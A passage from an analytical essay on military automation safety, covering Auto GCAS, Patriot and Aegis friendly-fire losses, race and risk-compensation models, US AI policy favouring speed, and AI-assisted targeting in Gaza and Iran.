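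In some of these cases, the software almost certainly prevented a crash. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre in May 2016, and the system rolled the F-16 upright before it could crash. Fighter Sweep reports that a student pilot's recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and that less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and the full recovery. Pilots can stay unconscious for much longer than that. The outlet's writer interviewed a number of F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system, which suggests that the ranking of the requirements worked.

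The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to this type of accident and says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But this is an estimate of what the system can do, and measuring its actual effect would require comparing death rates before and after its introduction.

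Testing was thorough by military standards. Air Combat Command reports 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If the pull-ups were independent tests, we could be 95% confident that the system fails less than about 0.18% of the time. But each flight included an average of 16 pull-ups, with the same aircraft, weather and terrain data. If only the flights count as independent tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2.9%.

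The laboratory counts only successes. An assessor would also need to know how often the system pulled up needlessly and how many F-16s hit the ground despite having it. Needless activations still concern designers, and *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) addresses them with a filter of the gentler type, which adjusts a command as little as possible. Still, twelve people are alive who would probably have died, and the known drawbacks are small in comparison. This case supports PER-04 better than any other in military automation.

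### Patriot before 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. It combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies threats and a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (2017) is an insider's history of the Patriot system by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with air and missile defence systems for more than 35 years. When he asked an engineer where the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from, he learned that the developers had adapted them from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to meet the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in air full of friendly and civilian aircraft, so the developers had in effect moved the rules out of their operational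 design domain.

When the US Army introduced the Patriot air defence system in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the result, although Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot had nearly engaged friendly aircraft. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Kahn and colleagues found from Army guidance that automatic engagement was the default by 2002.

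A series of operational tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The developers didn't fully correct this, and the crews' training never included the results. Meanwhile, the Army taught its officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and they became worse at tracking everything else in the sky, as the Army admitted in a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

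Patriot units did very well in the 2003 invasion of Iraq against ballistic missiles, the threat they had prepared for. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that they engaged all nine missiles that threatened their assigned areas. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles hurt anyone. But American crews also shot down allied aircraft in two of their eleven engagements (18%).

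### The loss of the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a nearby Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

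The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight groups of contributory factors. The most important software factor was the rule for recognising anti-radiation missiles. The programmers had based it on the many such missiles available around the world, which made it so broad that it covered a Tornado descending to land. The British inquiry thought the rule should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq. Recognising more types of missile, which may seem to make a system more capable, made a mistake more likely in this case.

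The rule also took into account whether the object answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that triggers a reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder. The Tornado didn't answer. Investigators concluded that its transponder had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that the crew may have had no cockpit warning of it. The missile battery could send encrypted queries (Mode 4) but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a factor, but loading them might not have saved the Tornado, since a transponder without power can't answer in any mode.

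The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. They were watching up to 50 tracks and couldn't see the wider airspace picture, which might have shown that the track was friendly. FlightGlobal describes the crew as newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence calls them "fully trained". Both may be accurate, because their course had taught them to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

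The crew had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. A slower reaction would have been better here, as it can be in a political crisis, but waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

Failures elsewhere also contributed. The planners of the return routes had not taken the missile batteries into account, and the instructions for flying without a working transponder were misleading. The inquiry's reviewer recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF signal with a control authority after take-off. This simple check would probably have revealed the fault hours earlier.

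### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They kept the computers in automatic mode but ordered the launchers to standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a battalion's computers showed a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference between radars had produced the track. The officer in charge, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the computers were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and steered towards a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, whom CBS News names as Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was killed.

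A press report in the AI Incident Database, based on a summary from US Central Command, gives a somewhat different version, in which both the battery and the coordination centre mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, the software or its users identified a missile that wasn't there, but the accounts differ on whether the jet was ever the intended target. If Hawley is right, a better missile made the accident worse, because one that couldn't search for a target by itself might have hit nothing.

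His version also shows how a safety measure can create a new danger. Putting the launchers on standby gave people a chance to intervene, but it also changed what a routine order meant. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

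It's not entirely clear how much of the firing was automatic. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified track. The British inquiry likewise says that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, but Hawley describes the shot at the F/A-18 as automatic. If all three are right, the lack of a human decision contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, although having a person decide did not prevent the loss of the Tornado.

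### What the numbers say about Patriot

The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were monitoring the sky, so friendly aircraft could have appeared on a Patriot screen millions of times. Two wrong shots in a million observations would be an error rate of 0.0002%. Three people still died, even though few of the image classifiers or language models tested so far come anywhere near a rate that low.

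The Defense Science Board counted about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, if 2% of friendly aircraft failed to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, there would be 80 unresponsive friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. The board found that Mode 4, an IFF mode, performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

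Patriot may still have saved more people than it killed. It did if the nine ballistic missiles would otherwise have killed at least four people in total, which is quite likely for missiles aimed at troops or towns. An assessor who looked only at total deaths could therefore call Patriot a success, and the board did call its missile defence a "substantial success". But pilots faced a new danger from their own side and had no say in how much of it was acceptable.

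The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that crews must be able to overrule the system, but doubts that more supervision will be enough. Like Bainbridge, he considers it unreasonable to expect people to watch a nearly autonomous system for hours and then step in at the right second. He also thinks high automation is necessary against a mass attack, when a crew that checked every shot would be overwhelmed. A crew may therefore have to switch from close checking to near-complete trust within minutes.

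After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force stopped letting Patriot crews fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot, which is often impractical to get against a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot didn't fire again in that campaign. The rule made American pilots safer from Patriot, but it would have left soldiers on the ground less safe if Iraq had continued to fire.

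The Army later taught its crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer and that operators still moved on before becoming truly proficient. He also wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Aegis and the airliner

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships. Kahn and colleagues compared it with Patriot in a 2024 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Both systems can identify tracks, recommend targets and, in their most automated mode, fire unless a person intervenes. Aegis crews can switch on its identification rules one at a time and can limit automatic IFF queries to a certain area. By contrast, Hawley describes Patriot's automatic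 mode as mostly all or nothing.

The larger difference is in how the two services use their systems. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the machine and the Navy towards people. Several trained sailors help identify a track, and a 1991 Navy manual warns them that the IFF equipment may be faulty. If the Navy's approach were enough, Aegis ships should not make the same mistakes as Patriot.

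In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time. Intelligence reports had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing. But the crew reported a military aircraft descending, as if to attack.

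Better software performance would not obviously have helped the Vincennes crew, since the correct altitude was already available. Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as an example of people relying too little on automation. The airliner might have landed safely if the Vincennes crew had trusted their computer more, and the Tornado might have if Patriot's crews had trusted theirs less. General advice to trust machines more, or to trust them less, could therefore have prevented only one of the two accidents.

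*Machine Failing* (2024) disputes that crews are mainly to blame. It argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents, and cites the Vincennes and the Patriot losses as examples. Another example is the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on sailors who were used to the older equipment.

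The two explanations of the Vincennes shootdown are compatible. Even when a computer has an aircraft's correct altitude, the crew can misread it if the display is hard to read during a battle. A test that checks only whether the data are correct will not detect this problem.

### USS Gettysburg in 2024

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024. The following month, another Aegis cruiser shot down an American jet.

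The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea after Yemen's Houthi movement attacked with drones and cruise missiles. According to a Navy investigation described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December the cruiser's crew mistook a Super Hornet coming in to land on the carrier for a cruise missile and shot it down. The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just in time. A minute later the Gettysburg fired at a second jet. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it and fell into the sea.

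This case closely resembles the Tornado's. Each jet was descending to land near the people who fired, so its path looked like an attack. Each time, the identification equipment failed without the right people knowing. The Gettysburg's IFF system had broken down in several ways during the deployment, and the sailors on duty didn't know that it wasn't working. The ship's data link, which should have shown the position of friendly aircraft, had also dropped out repeatedly. A helicopter landing on the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar of an early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems.

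The investigators still concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had not helped plan that day's attack on the Houthis. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

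The summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributes the accident to too little joint training, too little cross-checking among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion in the carrier group. It doesn't mention the faulty equipment, but Navy officers told The War Zone that the IFF fault was in the software and affected more than the cruisers, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting such deficiencies in Aegis. *Machine Failing* had warned against explaining accidents by the crew's conduct alone, which a reader of the official summary could easily do here.

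Aegis ships were also under attack. More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and a crew that hesitated too long could have lost a ship. As with Patriot, the readiness to fire that produced the good results also led to the bad one.

### Why the ground is an easier problem

Auto GCAS and the air-defence systems all have to recognise a danger within seconds and act on it, but they differ in several ways that could explain their results.

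Auto GCAS only has to compare two measurable heights, but no instrument can measure who is flying an object or what they intend. Patriot may have measured the Tornado's speed and descent perfectly, but it wrongly inferred the aircraft's identity from its flight path, so a more precise radar would not have corrected the mistake.

A wrong pull-up usually does little harm. The pilot loses an attack run but regains control of the aircraft a few seconds later. A missile, however, is very hard to call back once fired. Holding fire can be just as dangerous as firing wrongly, so air-defence engineers can't simply copy the rule that the system should do nothing when in doubt.

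Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, also owes some of its success to the absence of an opponent. Air defence systems face an enemy who can send missiles along routes that friendly aircraft use or attack the radar that searches for them. Because Auto GCAS relies on GPS, an enemy who falsified the signal might cause a needless pull-up or prevent a necessary one, though designers can include checks against this.

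Finally, Auto GCAS still does the job its engineers designed it for, while Patriot's job has expanded. The Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft, later adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles, and expects to use it against cruise missiles and drones. Each addition made Patriot more capable but also gave its software another way to misclassify a friendly jet. If the software had only had to recognise ballistic missiles, it would not have misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

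The systems differ in all these respects at once, so their records can't show which difference matters most. For the drone over the bridge, avoiding the pier is similar to Auto GCAS's task, since the pier doesn't move and braking is nearly harmless. Avoiding another aircraft is harder because that aircraft may also turn. Deciding whether to attack the aircraft would involve all of Patriot's difficulties.

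### Gaps in the record

Saves are much easier to count than near misses. A pilot usually has good reason to report that Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up, but perhaps nobody notices when an air-defence computer briefly mistakes an airliner for a missile and then corrects itself. The close calls of 1991 survived only as anecdotes. The Gettysburg investigators had a vivid account of the second shot partly because the jet's crew watched the missile pass.

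There is also no proper comparison group. Nobody knows how many allied aircraft Patriot crews would have shot down in 2003 without the automatic mode, or how many ballistic missiles they would have missed. The commander of the squadron that tested Auto GCAS told the Air Force Reserve Command that the system could have saved two people who died in a 2001 crash. But a fair comparison of F-16s with and without it would have to allow for possible differences in age and use, because the Air Force fitted the software only to aircraft with suitable digital computers.

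The most serious limit of this record as evidence about AI is that people wrote most of the rules these systems follow. After the Tornado's loss, investigators could look up Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones. A neural network that made the same mistake might contain no such rule to inspect. Its developers could retrain it with pictures of descending Tornados, but the new version would have no service record. Hawley noted in 2007 that Patriot's developers hoped to solve its classification problems partly with more artificial intelligence. That might reduce mistakes, but it would make the remaining ones harder to explain, and the crew would still have about a minute to decide.

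## Whether armed forces turn gains into safety or speed

The US Army gave Patriot harder jobs as the system improved, and any armed force can do the same with better AI. A drone that avoids obstacles more reliably can fly its old route with fewer crashes, or fly faster, lower and more often. The break-even calculation for the drone fleet shows how much extra use would cancel a safety gain, but not how much to expect. That depends on what commanders gain from bolder use and on what their rivals do. Economists and political scientists have modeled both, and the recent wars in Gaza and Iran provide some observations.

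### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means people take more risks with a system because it has become safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. The essay also contains a model in which a safer system can lead to more accidents.

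The model can describe a commander with one drone. The drone is worth $k$ if it stays on the ground, and using it adds a benefit $C$, which grows as the commander uses it more boldly. A lost drone is worth nothing. If $S$ measures how safe the drone's design is, its chance of surviving is $e^{-C/S}$, and the commander chooses $C$ to maximise

$$(k + C)\,e^{-C/S}$$

The best choice is $C = S - k$, provided that $S$ is larger than $k$. With $k$ at 0.5, the results are:

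| Safety of the design ($S$) | Limit on use | Chosen use ($C$) | Chance that the drone survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | None | 1.5 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 78% |

Without a limit on use, the commander uses the improved drone three times as boldly, so it is less likely to survive. The choice makes sense because the expected value rises from 0.61 to 0.94. But this result assumes that bolder use always brings more benefit. In the last row, an order or a physical limit holds use at the old level, so the whole improvement goes toward raising the drone's chance of survival.

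Civil aviation has gone through both stages. If aircraft still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced the crash rate, because passengers gain very little from reckless flying. A racing driver, and probably a combat pilot, gains a lot from a little more speed.

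*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, warns that fewer misclassifications can make a component more reliable without making the whole system safer. It also notes that people who have a safety device may take more risks until they face as much danger as before.

### A race between rivals

A commander who would prefer to be cautious may still take risks if a rival is about to get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this for teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI, though they say the model fits other technology races too. It works as follows:

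1. Each team has a capability $c$, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and $\mu$.
2. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins.
4. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. If $e = 0$, the teams don't mind who wins, and if $e = 1$, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

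Suppose two states with an enmity of 0.5 have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, and each knows the other's capability. If the stronger state chooses safety $s$, the weaker one can overtake it by choosing a level just below $s - 0.4$, and would then succeed with probability $s - 0.4$. Letting its rival win is worth $0.5s$, so it gives up if $0.5s$ is at least $s - 0.4$, which is true up to $s = 0.8$. The stronger state therefore chooses 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. In general, with a lead of $\Delta$ and an enmity of $e$, the winner's safety level is $\Delta/e$, capped at 1. At an enmity of 1, the risk in this case would be 60%.

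The effect of a capability gain depends on which state makes it. If the weaker state improves from 1.2 to 1.5, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises from 20% to 80%. If the stronger state improves by the same amount, its lead becomes large enough for it to choose complete safety, and the risk falls to zero. If both improve equally, the risk stays the same.

The next table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with $\mu = 2$.

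| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in these cases, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

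The effect of information is more surprising. Teams that know nothing, even about themselves, take the most care, whereas a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. This result relies on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that rule for two states developing a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

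$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of winning if $m$ is 1, and 98% if $m$ is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. But unless the race is highly decisive, the states take less risk when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because they may discover that they are too far apart to be worth competing. Secrecy is therefore poor general advice for making a race safer.

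### When competitors spend a safety advance

Engineers can also reduce how much performance a system must give up for safety, for example by inventing a better collision-avoidance filter. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the possible effects with a model of the safety-performance trade-off by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, each level of safety limits the performance a competitor can reach. After a safety advance, a competitor can keep its old performance at lower risk, or use some of the gain to outperform its rivals. If its rivals do the same, competition can eliminate the whole benefit.

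The exception is a competitor at its performance boundary, where any further performance is too expensive. It can't turn the advance into more performance, so the risk falls. Suppose a drone can see obstacles only 40 metres ahead, so it flies at 20 metres per second, the fastest speed at which it can stop within that distance. A sensor with twice the range would let it fly safely at 28 metres per second. If its motors can reach that speed, the owners may use the whole gain for speed. If the motors can reach only 22 metres per second, the drone needs 48 metres to stop and has 32 metres to spare.

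Careless competitors are already at the performance boundary, so even a small safety advance helps them. Among fairly careful competitors, a small advance may mostly encourage bolder use, and only a large one is sure to lower the risk. According to Modeling Cooperation, an advance can even increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold. The model also omits the possibility that safety research extends the performance boundary, which would let competitors at the boundary convert some of the safety gain into performance.

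*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Fudenberg and Koh's related model of two firms. In this model, the firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but a high risk prevents a race. Making a technology somewhat safer could thus start a race that the danger had prevented.

### How well the models fit armed forces

The models assume that a disaster harms every competitor equally. That is roughly true of a nuclear war, but a missile that hits the wrong house kills people who had no part in the race. Attackers who bear little of the harm have even less reason to be careful than the models suggest. Armed forces have much more reason to be careful when the victims are on their own side. In 2003, for example, the US Air Force restricted Patriot after the loss of the F/A-18, even though this weakened missile defence.

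Armstrong and colleagues also subtract safety from capability, so in their model every precaution slows a team down. In war, some precautions help the mission succeed. A drone that hits a pylon on the way to the bridge brings back no photographs, so a commander who wants to win will want obstacle avoidance even without any concern for safety. PER-04 is most convincing for precautions against failures like this, which ruin the mission as well as endangering people. It is much less convincing for checks that protect only bystanders, such as an extra pass over a building to see who goes in and out.

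Another questionable assumption is that there is one race with one prize. Armed forces compete for decades and can correct a policy after an accident. Rivals may also choose not to race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

There is some evidence that people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. This fits the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which each team knows only its own capability and weak teams take the most risk. But a laboratory game can't reproduce the stakes a general faces, such as a lost war or a court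 martial.

### The cost of slow and weak systems

These models include the harm that speed can cause but not the harm from delay. Suppose an enemy launcher fires every ten minutes, and each salvo kills two people on average. A target check that takes 30 minutes instead of ten allows two more salvos, which would kill about four people. If the longer check also lowers the chance of hitting a bus with 20 people on board from 5% to 1%, it saves 0.8 lives on average. The quick check is better here, even though it leads to more mistakes. Software that could do the longer check in ten minutes would prevent the deaths from the extra salvos and still reduce the risk to the bus.

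Delays in buying equipment can also kill soldiers. Those who wait two years for a better drone detector have to rely on the old one in the meantime, despite its known faults. Rejecting a mediocre system after testing doesn't make soldiers safer if the one they already use is worse.

Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation that studies military operations, argues that AI can protect civilians. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out that the debate has mainly been about how to keep AI from being indiscriminate, and ask how armed forces could use it to reduce harm. They start with the causes of past mistakes. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports an analysis of more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm over 20 years of military operations, all of which involved at least one of 12 pathways to harm. The researchers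 then looked for ways existing AI techniques could address the risk factors they had observed.

Starting with the particular mistakes that kill civilians is a better way to look for safety gains than hoping that general improvements will bring them. CNA (2022) says that no solution will eliminate the risk to civilians. The work shows where AI could help, but armed forces still have to build these tools and use them to protect civilians. Staff could use software that recognises a school in a satellite image to take the building off a target list, or they could use the time the software saves to add more targets.

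### American policy on speed

The United States has directly stated a preference for speed. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and orders officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend.

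The strategy contains several measures to enforce this:

- The department wants to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them.
- Test and evaluation, certification and permission to operate software are among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers".
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
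- Officials measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for the mission.

The unclassified text has no corresponding measure of accidents or civilian deaths, so an official whose budget depends on usage has good reason to turn a technical gain into more use.

The 30-day rule leaves little time to find rare failures. The drone fleet in the earlier example flies about 80 missions in 30 days but needs around 1,450 to show that its new software fails less often than the old. This example is somewhat unfair to the strategy, since the rule concerns commercial models and testers can check many office tasks much faster than flights. There is also a reasonable argument for frequent updates, since the Department of War says that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and recent agents broke fewer rules in customer-service tests. But reliability improved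 far less than accuracy in the same research, and language models in simulated crises did not become steadily more restrained.

The department had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. His memorandum described some of the office's work as redundant and cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. The armed services still run their own tests, but these are less independent because the services want the weapons they are testing.

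### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The best-known account of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. They told him that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, although the army knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 of those people would have been marked wrongly. The officers also said that in the early weeks of the war the army had permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Israeli army disputes their account. It denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools that help analysts.

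More is known about the pace of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a total of 13,000 after a month, while Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reports an official figure of 11,000 on the 32nd day. Hudson (2026), citing Reuters, writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

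Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg that 50 to 100 people had taken six months to plan for about 1,000 targets in the Iraq War, and that one person had now planned for twice as many in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target took about five minutes, though other people also check the targets. Palantir sells the software, so his figures should be treated with caution.

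On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) counted at least 168 dead, including over 100 children younger than 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. As of 24 March, members of Congress who had asked about the role of AI had not received an official explanation.

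Former military officials blame people rather than AI for the school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the base would have been on a list of targets the United States has compiled over decades, and that reviewers look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They had little reason to doubt an old entry unless they compared new satellite images with earlier ones. That comparison would have shown a new wall and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school.

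This strongly supports Lewis's argument, because software that compared the images or searched the web could have saved the children. The base had also been there for years, so a day's delay would probably have done the attackers little harm. But the strike was one of more than a thousand in 24 hours. Better software for selecting and processing targets makes that pace possible, but it doesn't make old database entries more accurate. The people who checked the list may have had less time for each target as a result, though the public evidence doesn't establish this.

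Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. This average covers all kinds of objects, so a commander can't use it to determine how often the system mistakes civilians for soldiers. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told the same outlet that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged.

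Hitting targets quickly has not won the war either. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. In late November, almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Performance rose enormously in terms of targets struck per day, but the result was much poorer in terms of mission success.

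### Separating the technology from the orders

In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off a third man's right arm. The survivor said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software did its task better than people had, and the men died because nobody then established who was in the vehicle.

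Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The Intercept published a version under a title that makes a stronger claim, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). But the number of strikes that used Maven's software is still classified, so a rise in deaths after its introduction can't show how many deaths the software caused. The lack of evidence for a benefit still matters because supporters claim the technology makes targeting more accurate.

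Changes in orders can by themselves have a large effect on the number of strikes. The United States carried out 124 air strikes in Somalia in 2025, nearly twice the previous annual record of 63, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). Early that year, Hegseth had ended a requirement for White House approval of strikes outside declared war zones, and a spokeswoman for the US command in Africa confirmed that the increase corresponded with his directive. Commanders also began to attack lower-level fighters regularly. Anyone attributing the additional strikes or deaths to better software would first have to account for these changes. The command also stopped publishing casualty estimates that year, which makes the software's effect even harder to judge.

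In Gaza, too, the program and the permitted number of civilian deaths affected the same strikes. A fair test would compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules, in the same period and against similar targets. Even the armed forces, which have the classified records, would find this difficult. Albergotti reports that AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, which are probably harder than buildings on an old list. Strikes that used AI could therefore go wrong more often than strikes that didn't, even if the software had improved every strike it was used for.

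## How defence safety assessors decide what is acceptable

There may never be a fair comparison of strikes with and without AI, but officials still have to decide whether a new system can enter service. American programmes make this decision under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) standard. Unlike the European Defence Agency's five-step method, it gives each hazard a risk level, and a named authority has to accept whatever risk remains.

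### An upgraded drone

Suppose the owners of the drone fleet want to replace its collision-avoidance software. When the old version detects another aircraft, it proposes a turn that the remote pilot has to confirm. The new version turns the drone without confirmation. It misses fewer aircraft, but it also reacts more often to clouds and birds.

In this invented case, the drone fleet flies 1,000 missions a year and meets another aircraft 20 times. One failure in 50 ends in a collision, since two aircraft that take no avoiding action usually still miss each other. One needless turn in 2,000 causes a collision with an aircraft that the drone would otherwise have passed safely.

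| Per year | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to avoid an aircraft | 2 | 0.8 |
| Collisions from these failures | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| Needless turns | 10 | 50 |
| Collisions from needless turns | 0.005 | 0.025 |
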